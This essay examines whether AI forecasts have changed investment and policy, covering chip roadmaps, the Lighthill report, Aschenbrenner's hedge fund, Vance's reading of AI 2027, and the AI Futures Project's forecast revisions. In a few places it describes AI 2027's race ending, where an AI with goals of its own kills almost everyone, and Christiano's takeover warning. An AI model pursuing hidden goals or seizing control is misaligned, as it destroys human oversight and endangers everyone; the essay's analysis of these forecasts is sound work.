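The forecasters in these invented cases have power only because people react to their forecasts. It is hard to tell whether real AI forecasts have had such effects, because forecasters, investors and officials all read the same news and can change their minds in the same month without influencing one another.

The cases below are judged on three criteria: the decision-maker names the forecast as a reason for acting, the decision came after the forecast and wasn't already under way, and there is a plausible account of what would have happened without the forecast. The third is the hardest to meet. A case counts as strong if it meets all three, moderate if it meets two and weak if it meets one. A citation alone proves little, because politicians and fund managers often look for a forecast that supports what they have already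 decided.

### Chips, robots and Japanese computers

Moore's law meets the standard best, because chip makers put it in writing. From 1992 the American Semiconductor Industry Association published a roadmap with dated targets for future chips, and an international version ran until 2016. Companies that made chip-printing machines could use it to see what their customers would want and in which year. Chips would have kept improving without the roadmap, since smaller components were cheaper and faster, but suppliers would have found it harder to be ready at the same time. The case is strong, though nobody knows how many years the industry gained.

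A forecast such as "AGI by 2027" doesn't specify what engineers should build, unlike the chip roadmap, which listed what each supplier had to deliver. If AI timelines speed up development, they probably do so by attracting money and making rivals nervous.

A pessimistic assessment may have slowed AI research in Britain. In 1972 the Science Research Council, which paid for much of the country's university science, asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill to assess the field. He concluded in his 1973 report that research on general-purpose robots had fallen far short of its promises. Programs that could handle toy problems failed on realistic ones because the number of possibilities to search grew explosively. British support for AI research then shrank for the rest of the decade, which is usually blamed on Lighthill.

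The historian Jon Agar showed in *What Is Science For?* (2020) that the council had given this apparently independent report some early direction. A council that already had doubts might have cut the money anyway, so the case is at best moderate evidence that the report changed funding. It also resembles Merton's bank, since having fewer researchers slows a field's progress, which then seems to prove the pessimist right.

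Japan's Fifth Generation project had the opposite effect. The Japanese government launched it in 1982 as a ten-year programme to build computers that could reason with large bodies of knowledge. In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck warned that the United States could lose its lead in computing. Britain had already sent a delegation to Tokyo to hear the plans, and a committee under John Alvey then recommended a national programme. The government announced one in 1983, worth about £350 million including industry's share. That year the American military research agency DARPA began its Strategic Computing programme, which spent about $1 billion over a decade.

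The evidence that forecasts changed investment is strong for Britain, because the Alvey committee was openly a response to Japan. It is moderate for the United States, because DARPA's managers had their own military reasons for wanting the programme, though the Japanese threat helped them sell it to Congress. In both countries, officials were also reacting to a rival's actual budget, so it is hard to say how much the forecasts added. The forecast that Japan would take the lead moved a great deal of public money, but it was wrong. It was probably not self-defeating, because Japan's specialised machines lost to cheap general-purpose computers, which would have happened without Alvey or DARPA.

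### The essay that became a hedge fund

Leopold Aschenbrenner published his 165-page essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, two months after OpenAI fired him over an alleged leak. The Decoder reports that he disputes the allegation. In a passage that Residual Research quotes, he predicted that machines would "outpace many college graduates" by 2025 or 2026 and that superintelligence would arrive by the end of the decade. He also expected the American government to take charge of AI development in a national project and argued that the United States had to stay ahead of China.

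That year Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund with the same name. Its backers included Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe. Goldman (2025) put the fund's size at $1.5 billion in an October profile of Aschenbrenner for *Fortune*. An investor told *Fortune* (2025) that he had based his pitch on how much AGI would affect the global economy.

Aschenbrenner reported that the fund returned 439 percent in the first half of 2026, according to The Decoder. Its assets peaked at $45 billion, a figure that Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* also gives. In July AI shares fell, the fund's lenders demanded more collateral, and it had to sell its public shares to Citadel, Ken Griffin's investment firm. NDTV's *He Was Called The "Nostradamus" Of AI, Then His Fund Lost Billions* put the fund's July loss at about 67 percent and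 its gain for the year so far at around 80 percent. These figures are consistent, since $100 invested at New Year would have become $539 by the end of June and about $178 after July.

Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*, from 19 November 2026, puts the fund's current assets at more than $10 billion. Most of that is in private companies, including an estimated $5 billion stake in Anthropic. Aschenbrenner is considering borrowing to invest again and raising new money in 2027.

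Investors put in their money after the essay was published and gave its forecast as their reason, which is strong evidence that a forecast can influence investment. Without the forecast, few of them would have trusted a newcomer in his early twenties with billions.

It is much less clear that the money brought AGI any closer. In March 2026 the fund's largest disclosed holding was Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells. It also held CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, and the crypto-mining firm Cipher Mining. Fortune (2026) read these holdings as a bet that electricity and computing capacity were the real bottlenecks. But a fund that buys listed shares usually pays other shareholders, not the company. The company benefits indirectly, because a higher share price makes it cheaper to raise new money. The Anthropic stake may have helped more directly, but $5 billion is less than 0.4 percent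 of the roughly $1.4 trillion valuation Anthropic hopes for when it lists its shares. Other investors would almost certainly have bought the stake if the fund had not.

The fund's effect on share prices was easier to see when its troubles pulled down prices across the market, as Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez (2026) report in *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month*. The trading firm Jane Street lost about $15 billion in July, partly on its stake in the fund. So people who believed in rapid AI progress and borrowed to bet on it ended up pushing down the shares they were betting on. Parmar, Doherty and White (2026) report in *SEC subpoenas Wall Street banks over Situational Awareness* that in August the American markets regulator sent banks subpoenas about the fund's trading.

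Some of the essay's predictions about infrastructure have come true, but that doesn't show that the essay influenced investment. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* lists several of these predictions, including his claim that only natural gas could power the largest AI data centres. Meta later ordered ten gas plants for one site, but it needed a lot of electricity quickly and would have needed it whatever Aschenbrenner had written. Influence is easier to test where the industry had to choose between his advice and its own plans. He asked whether anyone would "do the Manhattan Project in the UAE", expecting the answer to be no. Developers are now building a data centre complex there with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts.

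The evidence that his call for a national project changed policy is weak. In November 2024, five months after the essay, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. But Congress created the commission to watch for threats from China, so it might well have proposed something similar without the essay. Two years later, private companies still build the leading American models.

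### A memo from 2028

Most forecasts that affect investment do so slowly, but one scenario seemed to affect share prices within a day. On Sunday 22 February 2026 the small firm Citrini Research published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", written as a memo from June 2028. In the story, AI has replaced masses of office workers, unemployment has reached 10.2 percent and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38 percent. Share prices dropped the next day. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the drop might be the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

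"Partly" is an important qualification. A columnist at TheStreet blamed fears about AI for the worst of the damage, but conceded that most of the financial media were blaming President Trump's tariffs. Investors were also reading news about what AI agents could do. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026), which sets out a way to measure how such news moves share prices, doesn't treat 23 and 24 February as separate events because they overlap so closely. There is therefore little hope of separating the effect of one essay from that of everything else investors read on Monday 23 February.

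The fall was also small. *People are getting fake news on their phones* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that two days after publication, the S&P 500 was down less than 2 percent over the month. Software companies had lost about $2 trillion in value some weeks earlier, after Anthropic's Claude gained new abilities, so an actual product had done far more damage than the story. This is a moderate case because it has a citation and the right timing but no clear counterfactual.

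A larger fall in share prices could have made the story partly self-fulfilling. Economists at Goldman Sachs estimated that a 10 percent drop, if it lasted through the second quarter, would reduce American growth in 2026 by about half a percentage point. Citrini had called its post a scenario, not a prediction, but neither that label nor the economic arguments against the post did much to calm readers. The economist Tyler Cowen objected that if AI produces many more goods, somebody must earn the income from them, and prices will fall until most people can afford to buy. Citadel Securities, the trading firm that Griffin also owns, published a rebuttal.

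Longer-run evidence suggests that this kind of story doesn't usually affect share prices much. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) sorted 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles on AI risk from 2016 to 2025 by type of risk. It found no reliable sign that investors priced in the group covering job losses, inequality and environmental damage. Those topics may have opposite effects on different firms that cancel out, and the articles were news rather than forecasts.

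### When the forecaster is also the builder

Company leaders give forecasts while they raise money. In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI. Later that month OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres. Fortune noted in October 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic were both betting that AGI would come soon, and that this belief was "worth billions" to them.

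The timing fits, and investors in these companies surely know what their leaders expect. But they also see products, revenue and private test results, and nobody can say how much they would have invested if the leaders had kept quiet about dates. The case is moderate. A company leader's forecast is also partly a plan. When the head of an AI company predicts AGI within two years, he is telling investors what he intends to spend their money on, much as Gordon Moore was when he predicted progress in chips and ran a company that made them. (Whether such stakes bias the forecasts is a separate matter.)

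### Did the forecasts start a race?

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race could be dangerous even if no race existed. It could make cooperation harder, raise the risk of conflict and encourage developers to neglect safety. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence of a Chinese government effort to reach superintelligence first, and that American talk of a race might provoke one. Both papers describe how a forecast might fulfil itself, but neither measures whether any forecast has done so.

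Chinese reactions to *AI 2027* offer a small test of whether such forecasts provoke China, since people there would first have to notice them. The scenario describes a race between American developers and a fictional Chinese company, DeepCent, in which China steals an American model. Within a day of its publication in April 2025, the news platforms Sina Finance and The Paper carried an article about it, but the article's timeline left out everything to do with China. A discussion on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, drew 155,480 views. Many contributors complained of bias against China, and some suspected that the authors wanted to influence American policy. Elsewhere it drew hardly any readers. The only full Chinese translation found in a search that month had 105 views, and one of the more faithful summaries, which its author labelled science fiction, had 24.

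The *AI 2027* website stayed accessible in China. This might mean that the authorities didn't consider a race to superintelligence a sensitive subject, or only that too few people were reading about it to make blocking the site worthwhile. The evidence covers little more than the first few days, and it doesn't show what Chinese officials read in private or that *AI 2027* made China race.

Officials in Washington talked about a race before any of these forecasts were published, and they had treated new technologies as a contest with China for more than a decade. Trump said in September 2026 that whoever wins in AI wins, but he could have got that idea without AI forecasters.

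### The vice president reads *AI 2027*

The American vice president, JD Vance, is the best-documented reader of an AI forecast. Ross Douthat interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead author, on his *New York Times* podcast in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025), dated 15 May. Vance appeared on the same show six days later, in *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies* (2025), and told Douthat that he had read Kokotajlo's paper.

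Douthat asked Vance whether the government could bring about a pause if AI became too dangerous. Vance said he didn't know. *Could the Vatican mediate US-China AI peace?* quotes him as worrying that if America paused and China did not, Americans might end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Vance also said he would welcome moral leadership on AI from the Pope.

Some people who follow AI policy took this answer as a sign that *AI 2027* had backfired, because the scenario presented a pause as a way of losing to China. Others were impressed that a sitting vice president would discuss a pause at all, and didn't dismiss it. The second reading seems fairer to the forecast. Vance didn't need *AI 2027* to make him think about rivals or dislike regulation. Two months before it came out, he had warned a summit in Paris that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry (Fortune, 2025). But the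 scenario may well have given him the idea that a government might need to pause.

The forecast didn't change what Vance did, as far as anyone can tell. In early September 2026 he was uneasy about some uses of AI, and Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) noted how much his tone differed from the administration's. Two weeks later he rejected calls to slow AI down. Vance named the forecast and talked about it soon after it appeared, which is strong evidence that forecasts reach people in power but weak evidence that they change policy.

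### Washington in the autumn of 2026

The calls that Vance rejected came from the companies. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that humanity might lose control of AI and that developers should slow down. He proposed independent oversight of model development, industry-wide regulation and a global agreement. Altman and Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with both men's companies, publicly agreed. *万斯称AI公司主动寻求监管像“特洛伊木马”，特朗普拒绝放缓AI发展* (凤凰网, 2026) gives the fullest account of the week.

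Trump angrily called recent concerns about AI risks a "hoax" (Global News, *Trump calls recent concerns about AI risks a “hoax” and a “SICK conspiracy”*). Vance thought it strange that leading AI companies were begging the government to regulate them, and compared their request to a "Trojan horse" (Sunil, 2026, *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*). Some of the companies were preparing to sell shares to the public at the time (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*). Like the basketball players in Rochberg's example, Vance discounted a prediction because of who was making it. The companies' expertise didn't persuade him because he suspected their motives.

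But within three weeks Trump had announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

The case that the September warnings led to the new body is weak, because only the timing connects them. Vance gave a different reason for concern. IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (2026) reports that at the end of September he dismissed the idea of AI seizing nuclear weapons, but warned that the most powerful models already posed serious cybersecurity risks. That concern is about existing systems and doesn't depend on a timeline. The government had also stepped in before Amodei's essay, when it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June. And Democrats were attacking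 Trump's resistance to regulation in the midterm campaign.

METR's November report found that AI was speeding up AI research, and a second wave of warnings followed. According to Mowshowitz, the AI Futures Project shortened its timelines and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel came to expect superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz put the chance of an AI that can take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat under one half. He thought many people should have changed their minds months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast their own work was going.

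In three days of talks and an interview with Patel, Paul Christiano warned that AI systems might take over within six to twelve months. He called for a pause until researchers are much better at controlling AI and keeping it secure. If the labs pause because of what he said, no one will be able to test his conditional estimate for the next three years.

So far these warnings have mainly affected other forecasters. A policymaker who sees several experts shorten their timelines in the same week may mistake this for independent confirmation, when the experts were all reacting to one report. Christiano could act on his forecasts unusually directly, because he sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, but only a few weeks have passed, too few to judge whether he has changed anything there.

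Published forecasts can't be shown to have influenced the frontier AI bills that members of Congress put forward in 2026. The forecasts' warnings may have added to general alarm that made the bills easier to propose. Showing a more direct link would require a sponsor to name a forecast as a reason for a bill, or for one of its deadlines or thresholds.

### What experiments on readers have found

Experiments can provide the comparison these cases lack, because the researcher decides who sees the forecast. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total for *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). They randomly assigned people to read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more concerned about catastrophe and no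 less concerned about present harms. Participants still worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told different groups of American adults that experts expected transformative AI by 2026, 2030 or 2060. The earlier dates did little to increase support for policies such as retraining and a basic income. So a risk estimate may frighten people more than a date does, though reading one survey item is very different from seeing months of news coverage. These experiments also tested ordinary members of the public. Investors and officials, who have more power over AI, may react quite differently.

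### Leicht's complaint

In *Powerless Predictions*, written a month after *AI 2027* came out, the policy writer Anton Leicht argued that major AI forecasts had barely improved policy work. He criticized the groups closest to the forecasters, mainly AI safety advocates, for ignoring good predictions when planning campaigns. Many people were making forecasts or lobbying for laws, he wrote, but hardly anyone was working out what the forecasts implied for political strategy.

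Some policy professionals told Leicht that this work does go on, but in secret. He doubted it, replying that the campaigns of 2023 and 2024 would have looked better planned if it did, and that safety advocates had always been willing to publish other sensitive material.

One of Leicht's examples is SB 1047, a Californian bill that identified dangerous models largely by the computing power used to train them. He thought its supporters should have foreseen that computing power would become a less and less precise measure of danger. That seems right. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, he objected that smaller models might turn out to be just as dangerous. Leicht also blamed advocates for failing to foresee the party polarisation that led to the repeal of President Biden's executive order on AI. This is less convincing, because predicting that Trump would repeal the order wouldn't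 have stopped him.

Leicht thinks forecasts matter more in AI than in most areas of policy because opportunities to regulate AI are so brief. Commercial and military incentives usually block regulation, but politicians become willing to act for a short time after a shock, such as a major misuse of AI or a visible wave of job losses. The groups that have prepared for that particular shock then get to shape the response.

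Events since then mostly support him. Vance read *AI 2027* and didn't change course, but the administration acted once it worried about what existing models could do to computer security. Sarma and colleagues also find that decision-makers have historically underused forecasts. The Fifth Generation is the main exception. British ministers in 1983 had a named rival, a published budget and a committee with a plan ready for them to approve, which suggests what was missing in Vance's case.

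Leicht's remedy is for each policy organisation to bet on one narrow prediction. A group that expects job losses to come first would ally itself with trade unions and prepare labour policies, accepting that it may become nearly irrelevant if events turn out differently. Aschenbrenner made a similar bet with money, on electricity and computing power, which paid well but quickly went wrong in July. Leicht's advice would make it harder for forecasters to stay neutral, because an organisation whose survival depends on one prediction will find it hard to announce that the prediction has become less likely.

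Sarma and colleagues offer a different explanation for why officials neglect forecasts. Knowing that an event has a 20 percent chance doesn't help officials much if they don't know whether they can change it. The researchers recommend conditional forecasts instead. Vance had asked for something very close to one when he wondered what would happen if America paused and China did not.

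## What happened when the AI 2027 forecasters began to recommend policy?

The AI Futures Project, whose scenario Vance had read, later took up a version of his question by asking what would happen if the United States and China slowed down together. By then its members were recommending that the two countries do so. Between April 2025 and November 2026, the group published a forecast, then a plan, then a blog post containing both. It kept dated records of its numbers throughout, so its move into advocacy is better documented than that of any other AI forecasters.

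### From a prediction to a plan

When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that it was "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that their goal was predictive accuracy. In the story, a fictional American company automates its own AI research during 2027 and has a superintelligent system by the end of the year. In the "race" ending, the company carries on despite signs that its AI has goals of its own, and the AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, the company spends a few months switching to a safer design, and humanity survives.

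The AI 2027 group had views on policy from the start. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, had founded the Center for AI Policy, which advises American politicians. Within weeks of publication, Kokotajlo and colleagues said they might start on policy recommendations, and that the outlines wouldn't surprise anyone who had listened to their podcasts.

In July 2026, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues published *AI 2040*. They called its scenario "Plan A" because it was a recommendation and not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, AI companies make all their research public, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

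The full text of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents governments' adoption of Plan A as a recommendation and what happens afterwards as a prediction. Plan A is therefore a conditional forecast, and it is especially open to advocacy bias because the group wants the condition to come true and nobody can check the forecast unless it does. The group knows about this problem and complains that everyone in AI policy expects great results from their own proposals. Its remedy is "scenario scrutiny", which means writing out step by step how a proposal would succeed and seeing where the story becomes implausible.

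Scenario scrutiny can produce results its writers didn't want. In AXRP's August 2026 interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland recalls that the team tried for a while to write a slowdown ending in which humanity had plenty of time to make AI safe. They couldn't make the geopolitics believable, so the published ending depends on luck. Still, writers who test their own plan also choose the events it faces, and a plan that works in one detailed future may fail in most others.

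On 10 November 2026 the group put a forecast and a recommendation in the same post. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". That milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI that could automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. In the next paragraph, they called for the industry to pause, or at least slow down a great deal, and for an international agreement to follow. They argued that companies are not on track to make such a system safe and that China could probably steal the recipe for it.

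### Why "2027"?

Long before the group recommended any policy, critics had accused it of putting persuasion first. In April 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, yet the group's scenario placed it in 2027 and used that year in its title.

The year in the title of AI 2027 was the mode, the single most likely year for AGI to arrive. The median, the date by which a forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived, can be much later. For example, a forecaster might give AGI a 10 percent chance of arriving before 2027, 16 percent in 2027, 13 percent in 2028 and 11 percent in 2029, with the other 50 percent spread thinly over later decades. The mode is then 2027 and the median is the end of 2029. If this forecaster put the mode in a title, they would be using a year in which they think there is an 84 percent chance that AGI will not arrive.

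Scott Alexander, who rewrote the scenario to make it more readable, explained why it kept the 2027 date in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, published the day the scenario came out. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the project began but slipped to 2028 during the writing. The team kept 2027 because it was still his most likely year and "because it would be annoying to change".

A more principled reason was that a story taking the most likely turn at every step will leave out most delays. Kokotajlo and colleagues gave three examples, each with a 30 percent chance: a market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest. None belongs in a most-likely story, but if they are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent. A scenario without shocks will therefore usually move faster than its authors' median forecast.

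This explains the story's pace better than it explains the title. The team voted on the name, and Kokotajlo has since said only one of his other choices, "What Superintelligence Looks Like", would have been better. Lifland has said catchiness wasn't an explicit consideration. But persuasion was certainly one of the project's aims. He told AXRP that a scenario reaches a wide audience and makes the subject feel more urgent than an abstract argument does, and Alexander hoped the story would make a timeline of three to five years feel plausible.

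The race ending also makes human extinction look more certain than its authors believed it would be, even if the rest of the story came true. Lifland put the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans at less than 50 percent, and he recalled that many of his co-authors were close to 50 percent.

The group disclosed its later medians where most readers wouldn't look. The website mentioned them in a footnote, and Alexander's launch post described the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", while the front page called it "our best guess". By January 2026, the group had published a slower forecast, and the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* was reporting that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom".

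The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objected that several newspapers had compared the old mode with figures from a new model, and had presented Lifland's settings for that model as Kokotajlo's view. It also acknowledged that the group hadn't reported its old medians "very prominently". The newspapers were right that the forecasts had moved later, since Kokotajlo's median had gone from 2028 to the end of 2030. Two months earlier, the group had added a paragraph to the scenario's front page saying that it didn't know when AGI would arrive and that its medians had been later than 2027. Lifland told the AXRP podcast that the name "AI 2027" had drawn more attention to the exact year than he had expected, though he thought many readers had still changed their minds in the right direction.

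Nobody has shown that any of the forecasters published a probability they didn't believe, so the charge of dishonest reporting is unsupported. The criticism of how they presented their forecasts is mostly right. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, the mode is earlier than the median, so a group that puts the mode in its title and the medians in a footnote will seem more alarmed than it is.

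### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the timelines model behind AI 2027. The model mainly extrapolates METR's estimates of AI's "time horizon", the length of tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take skilled humans. It predicts when that horizon will be long enough for a "superhuman coder", an AI that could do the work of a company's best programmers much faster.

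Lifland and his fellow modeller, Nikola Jurkovic, gave roughly 40 percent of their probability to a curve on which each doubling of the horizon takes 10 percent less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next takes 4.05, and the next about 3.6. All the doublings together, however many there are, take

4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

The curve therefore reaches an infinite time horizon in under four years, whatever the starting horizon. When Peter Johnson, another critic, changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 billionths of a second, the model's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, though its median moved to 2035.

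titotal had other objections:

- The model also assumed that AI was speeding up AI research. Run backwards, it implied that progress in 2025 was about 66 percent faster than in 2022, although Jurkovic's own estimate of the help from AI tools was 3 to 30 percent.
- One part of the write-up fitted a curve to scores on a test of AI research skill, but the simulation used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves.
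- Other curves fitted METR's few data points just as well and gave dates years apart.
- A graph that Kokotajlo and Alexander had shared, with new AI systems plotted against it, didn't come from the model at all.

The graph matters most for advocacy bias because its error made progress look faster than the model predicted. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) later found that real time horizons had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the model that matched the scenario, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the graph's curve.

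Lifland and Kokotajlo replied quickly, accepted several of the errors and paid titotal $500 for finding them, but defended the project as a whole. They argued that all AGI forecasts need guesses about quantities nobody has measured, and that publishing a flawed model at least lets other people criticise the guesses. They thought theirs was the least bad model available and invited critics to build a better one. titotal thought that a model this weak shouldn't influence anyone's life decisions, and that people should prefer plans that work across a wide range of AI futures.

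Titotal mostly won on the technical points. Lifland at first replied that the critique wouldn't move the authors' medians much, then edited the reply to say that it might. His median for AGI went from 2031 to 2033 that July, partly because of corrections to the model. Lifland has the better case on the value of the exercise, since titotal could find the errors only because the group had published its code.

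Lifland also said he was reluctant to add a prominent warning that the model relied on judgement as well as data, because some readers might then dismiss a forecast he considered informative. He added that this might be motivated reasoning. His reluctance is a small example of a forecaster deciding how much doubt to show based on how readers will react, and he deserves credit for disclosing it publicly.

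### Did the numbers lean towards alarm?

If wanting a pause had distorted the forecasts, the dates should have come out too early. The group's revisions give a partial test.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) moved the predicted date for fully automated coding three to five years later. Most of the change came from fixing the model rather than from new evidence about AI. With Lifland's settings, the shift was about five years: two because the old model had overestimated how much AI would speed up research along the way, one because it had ignored the computing power that experiments need, one because of slower expected growth in computing power and staff, and one from updated estimates of other quantities. Part of the two-year correction came from fixing a bug. The old model had also not properly accounted for diminishing returns to research.

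All four corrections pushed the date later. If the errors had been independent and equally likely to go either way, the chance of all four going the same way would have been one in eight. This is weak evidence that the original model was biased towards early dates. Lifland had already suspected this, since his own median for a superhuman coder was 2030, while the model's estimate was December 2028.

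*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved the forecast date for the "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers, earlier. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved it slightly earlier again in August. The large change came in November. The table's rows use different milestones, so they show the direction of each change but do not form a single continuous series.

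| Revision | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to January 2026 | AGI | 2028 to end of 2030 | 2031 to start of 2035 | Corrections to the model |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 to mid-2028 | Early 2032 to mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 to November 2027 | Mid-2030 to January 2030 | New methods using coding speed and revenue |
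| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 to 2027 | After 2028 to 2027 | METR's report |

Revisions in both directions rule out the crudest kind of advocacy bias, in which all new evidence is taken to make the danger more urgent. The December revision also counts in the group's favour because it made their own plan look less urgent. They had been working on *AI 2040* for about half a year when they moved their date for automated coding later.

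But revisions in both directions don't rule out a constant bias. A forecaster who believed 2030, then 2033, then 2031, but always published a date two years earlier, would publish 2028, 2031 and 2029 and look just as open-minded. The bias also doesn't have to be deliberate. Lifland's median for AGI was 2060 in 2021, when he assumed that people in AI safety were biased or selected towards early dates. By mid-2024 it had fallen to 2035, and he thinks the last drop, from 2038, came at least partly from spending time around people with shorter timelines.

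A better safeguard is to say in advance which evidence would change the forecast. In December 2025, Kokotajlo said he would move his dates earlier if time horizons kept growing at the same pace or if AI revenue at least quadrupled in 2026, and later if revenue only doubled. He also wanted better data on how much AI speeds up programmers. The changes in April and August rested largely on this kind of evidence, but there was still room for judgement. In April he cut his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because a new Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him.

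His December forecast may even have leaned toward later dates, which would be unlikely from a campaigner trying to frighten people. He wrote that he had private information pointing to earlier dates and expected to move his median earlier in his next update, but he left it where it was. A forecaster who expects to move a date earlier next month should normally move it now. He also said that he ought to err on the side of caution, which for him meant later dates.

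### How the group graded itself

A constant bias in forecasts can be detected only by comparing predictions with events. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025 with what had happened. They found that progress on the measurable predictions had been about 65 percent as fast as predicted, and later revised that figure to 75 percent. By August, their estimate was 70 to 90 percent.

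AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72 to 85 percent by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5 percent. It predicted that OpenAI's valuation would reach $500 billion in June, but that happened in October. OpenAI's annual revenue rate reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

AI 2027 described faster progress than the forecasters' median predictions, so real progress at 65 percent of the scenario's pace doesn't show that their actual probabilities were wrong. At that pace, they calculated, the scenario's transition from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to the middle of 2029, which is close to what Kokotajlo believed when he published it.

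They also averaged over categories, which they thought was the better measure, although averaging over individual predictions would have given a higher score of 75 percent, with a median of 84. They were more lenient on the predictions without numbers, most of which they judged to be on pace. For example, the scenario had people giving AI agents instructions through workplace chat programs, and the forecasters judged this correct in spirit although they didn't think it had become especially common.

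### The four percent surprise

The METR report that changed the group's mind in November estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR wouldn't have been surprised by any multiple from 1.3 to 3, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. (Taking 80 percent of the doubling on a logarithmic scale gives 2^0.8, or about 1.74.) By this measure, AI progress was five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

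Speeding up overall progress 1.7 times takes much more than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, because research also needs computing power for experiments, which faster staff can't create. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guessed in April that doubling overall progress would take about a fivefold speed-up in labour. The AI Futures Project's model seemed to require about an eightfold speed-up.

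In August, Kokotajlo's version of the model, the group's most aggressive, had given less than a 4 percent chance to a speed-up that large by November. If METR is right, that model made rapid progress look much too unlikely, which counts against the view that the group had been exaggerating. The December revision had moved the dates later largely by reducing how much AI would speed up research before full automation. The model it replaced had bugs and left out diminishing returns, but its estimate of that speed-up may have been closer to the truth.

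The surprise shows less if METR's central estimate is too high. At the bottom of METR's range, a total speed-up of 1.3 with 80 percent of it due to AI gives a multiplier of only about 1.2. METR (2026) had shown in July how much such estimates depend on assumptions, when it tried to work out the productivity of Anthropic's researchers from an eightfold rise in the code that contributors produced. Its formula was

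U = [β g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1)),

where U is the gain in productivity, β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, g is how much faster AI makes an hour of coding, and σ measures how easily extra code can make up for less of other kinds of work. Suppose researchers spent half their time coding and AI makes coding four times as fast. If σ is 0.5, they become 1.8 times as productive. If σ is 2, they become 2.5 times as productive.

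The group's response to the surprise was also less well supported than its headline, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", suggests. One of its methods kept the existing model but discarded every simulated future that didn't match METR's figure. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher then fell to February 2027. But in Kokotajlo's version of the model, fewer than one run in 25 had reached a speed-up of 1.7 by November, so this date relies on unusual runs of a model that had just failed a test. Lifland and colleagues suggested some reasons for the failure but reached no firm conclusion. Simpler extrapolations that didn't depend on the full model gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

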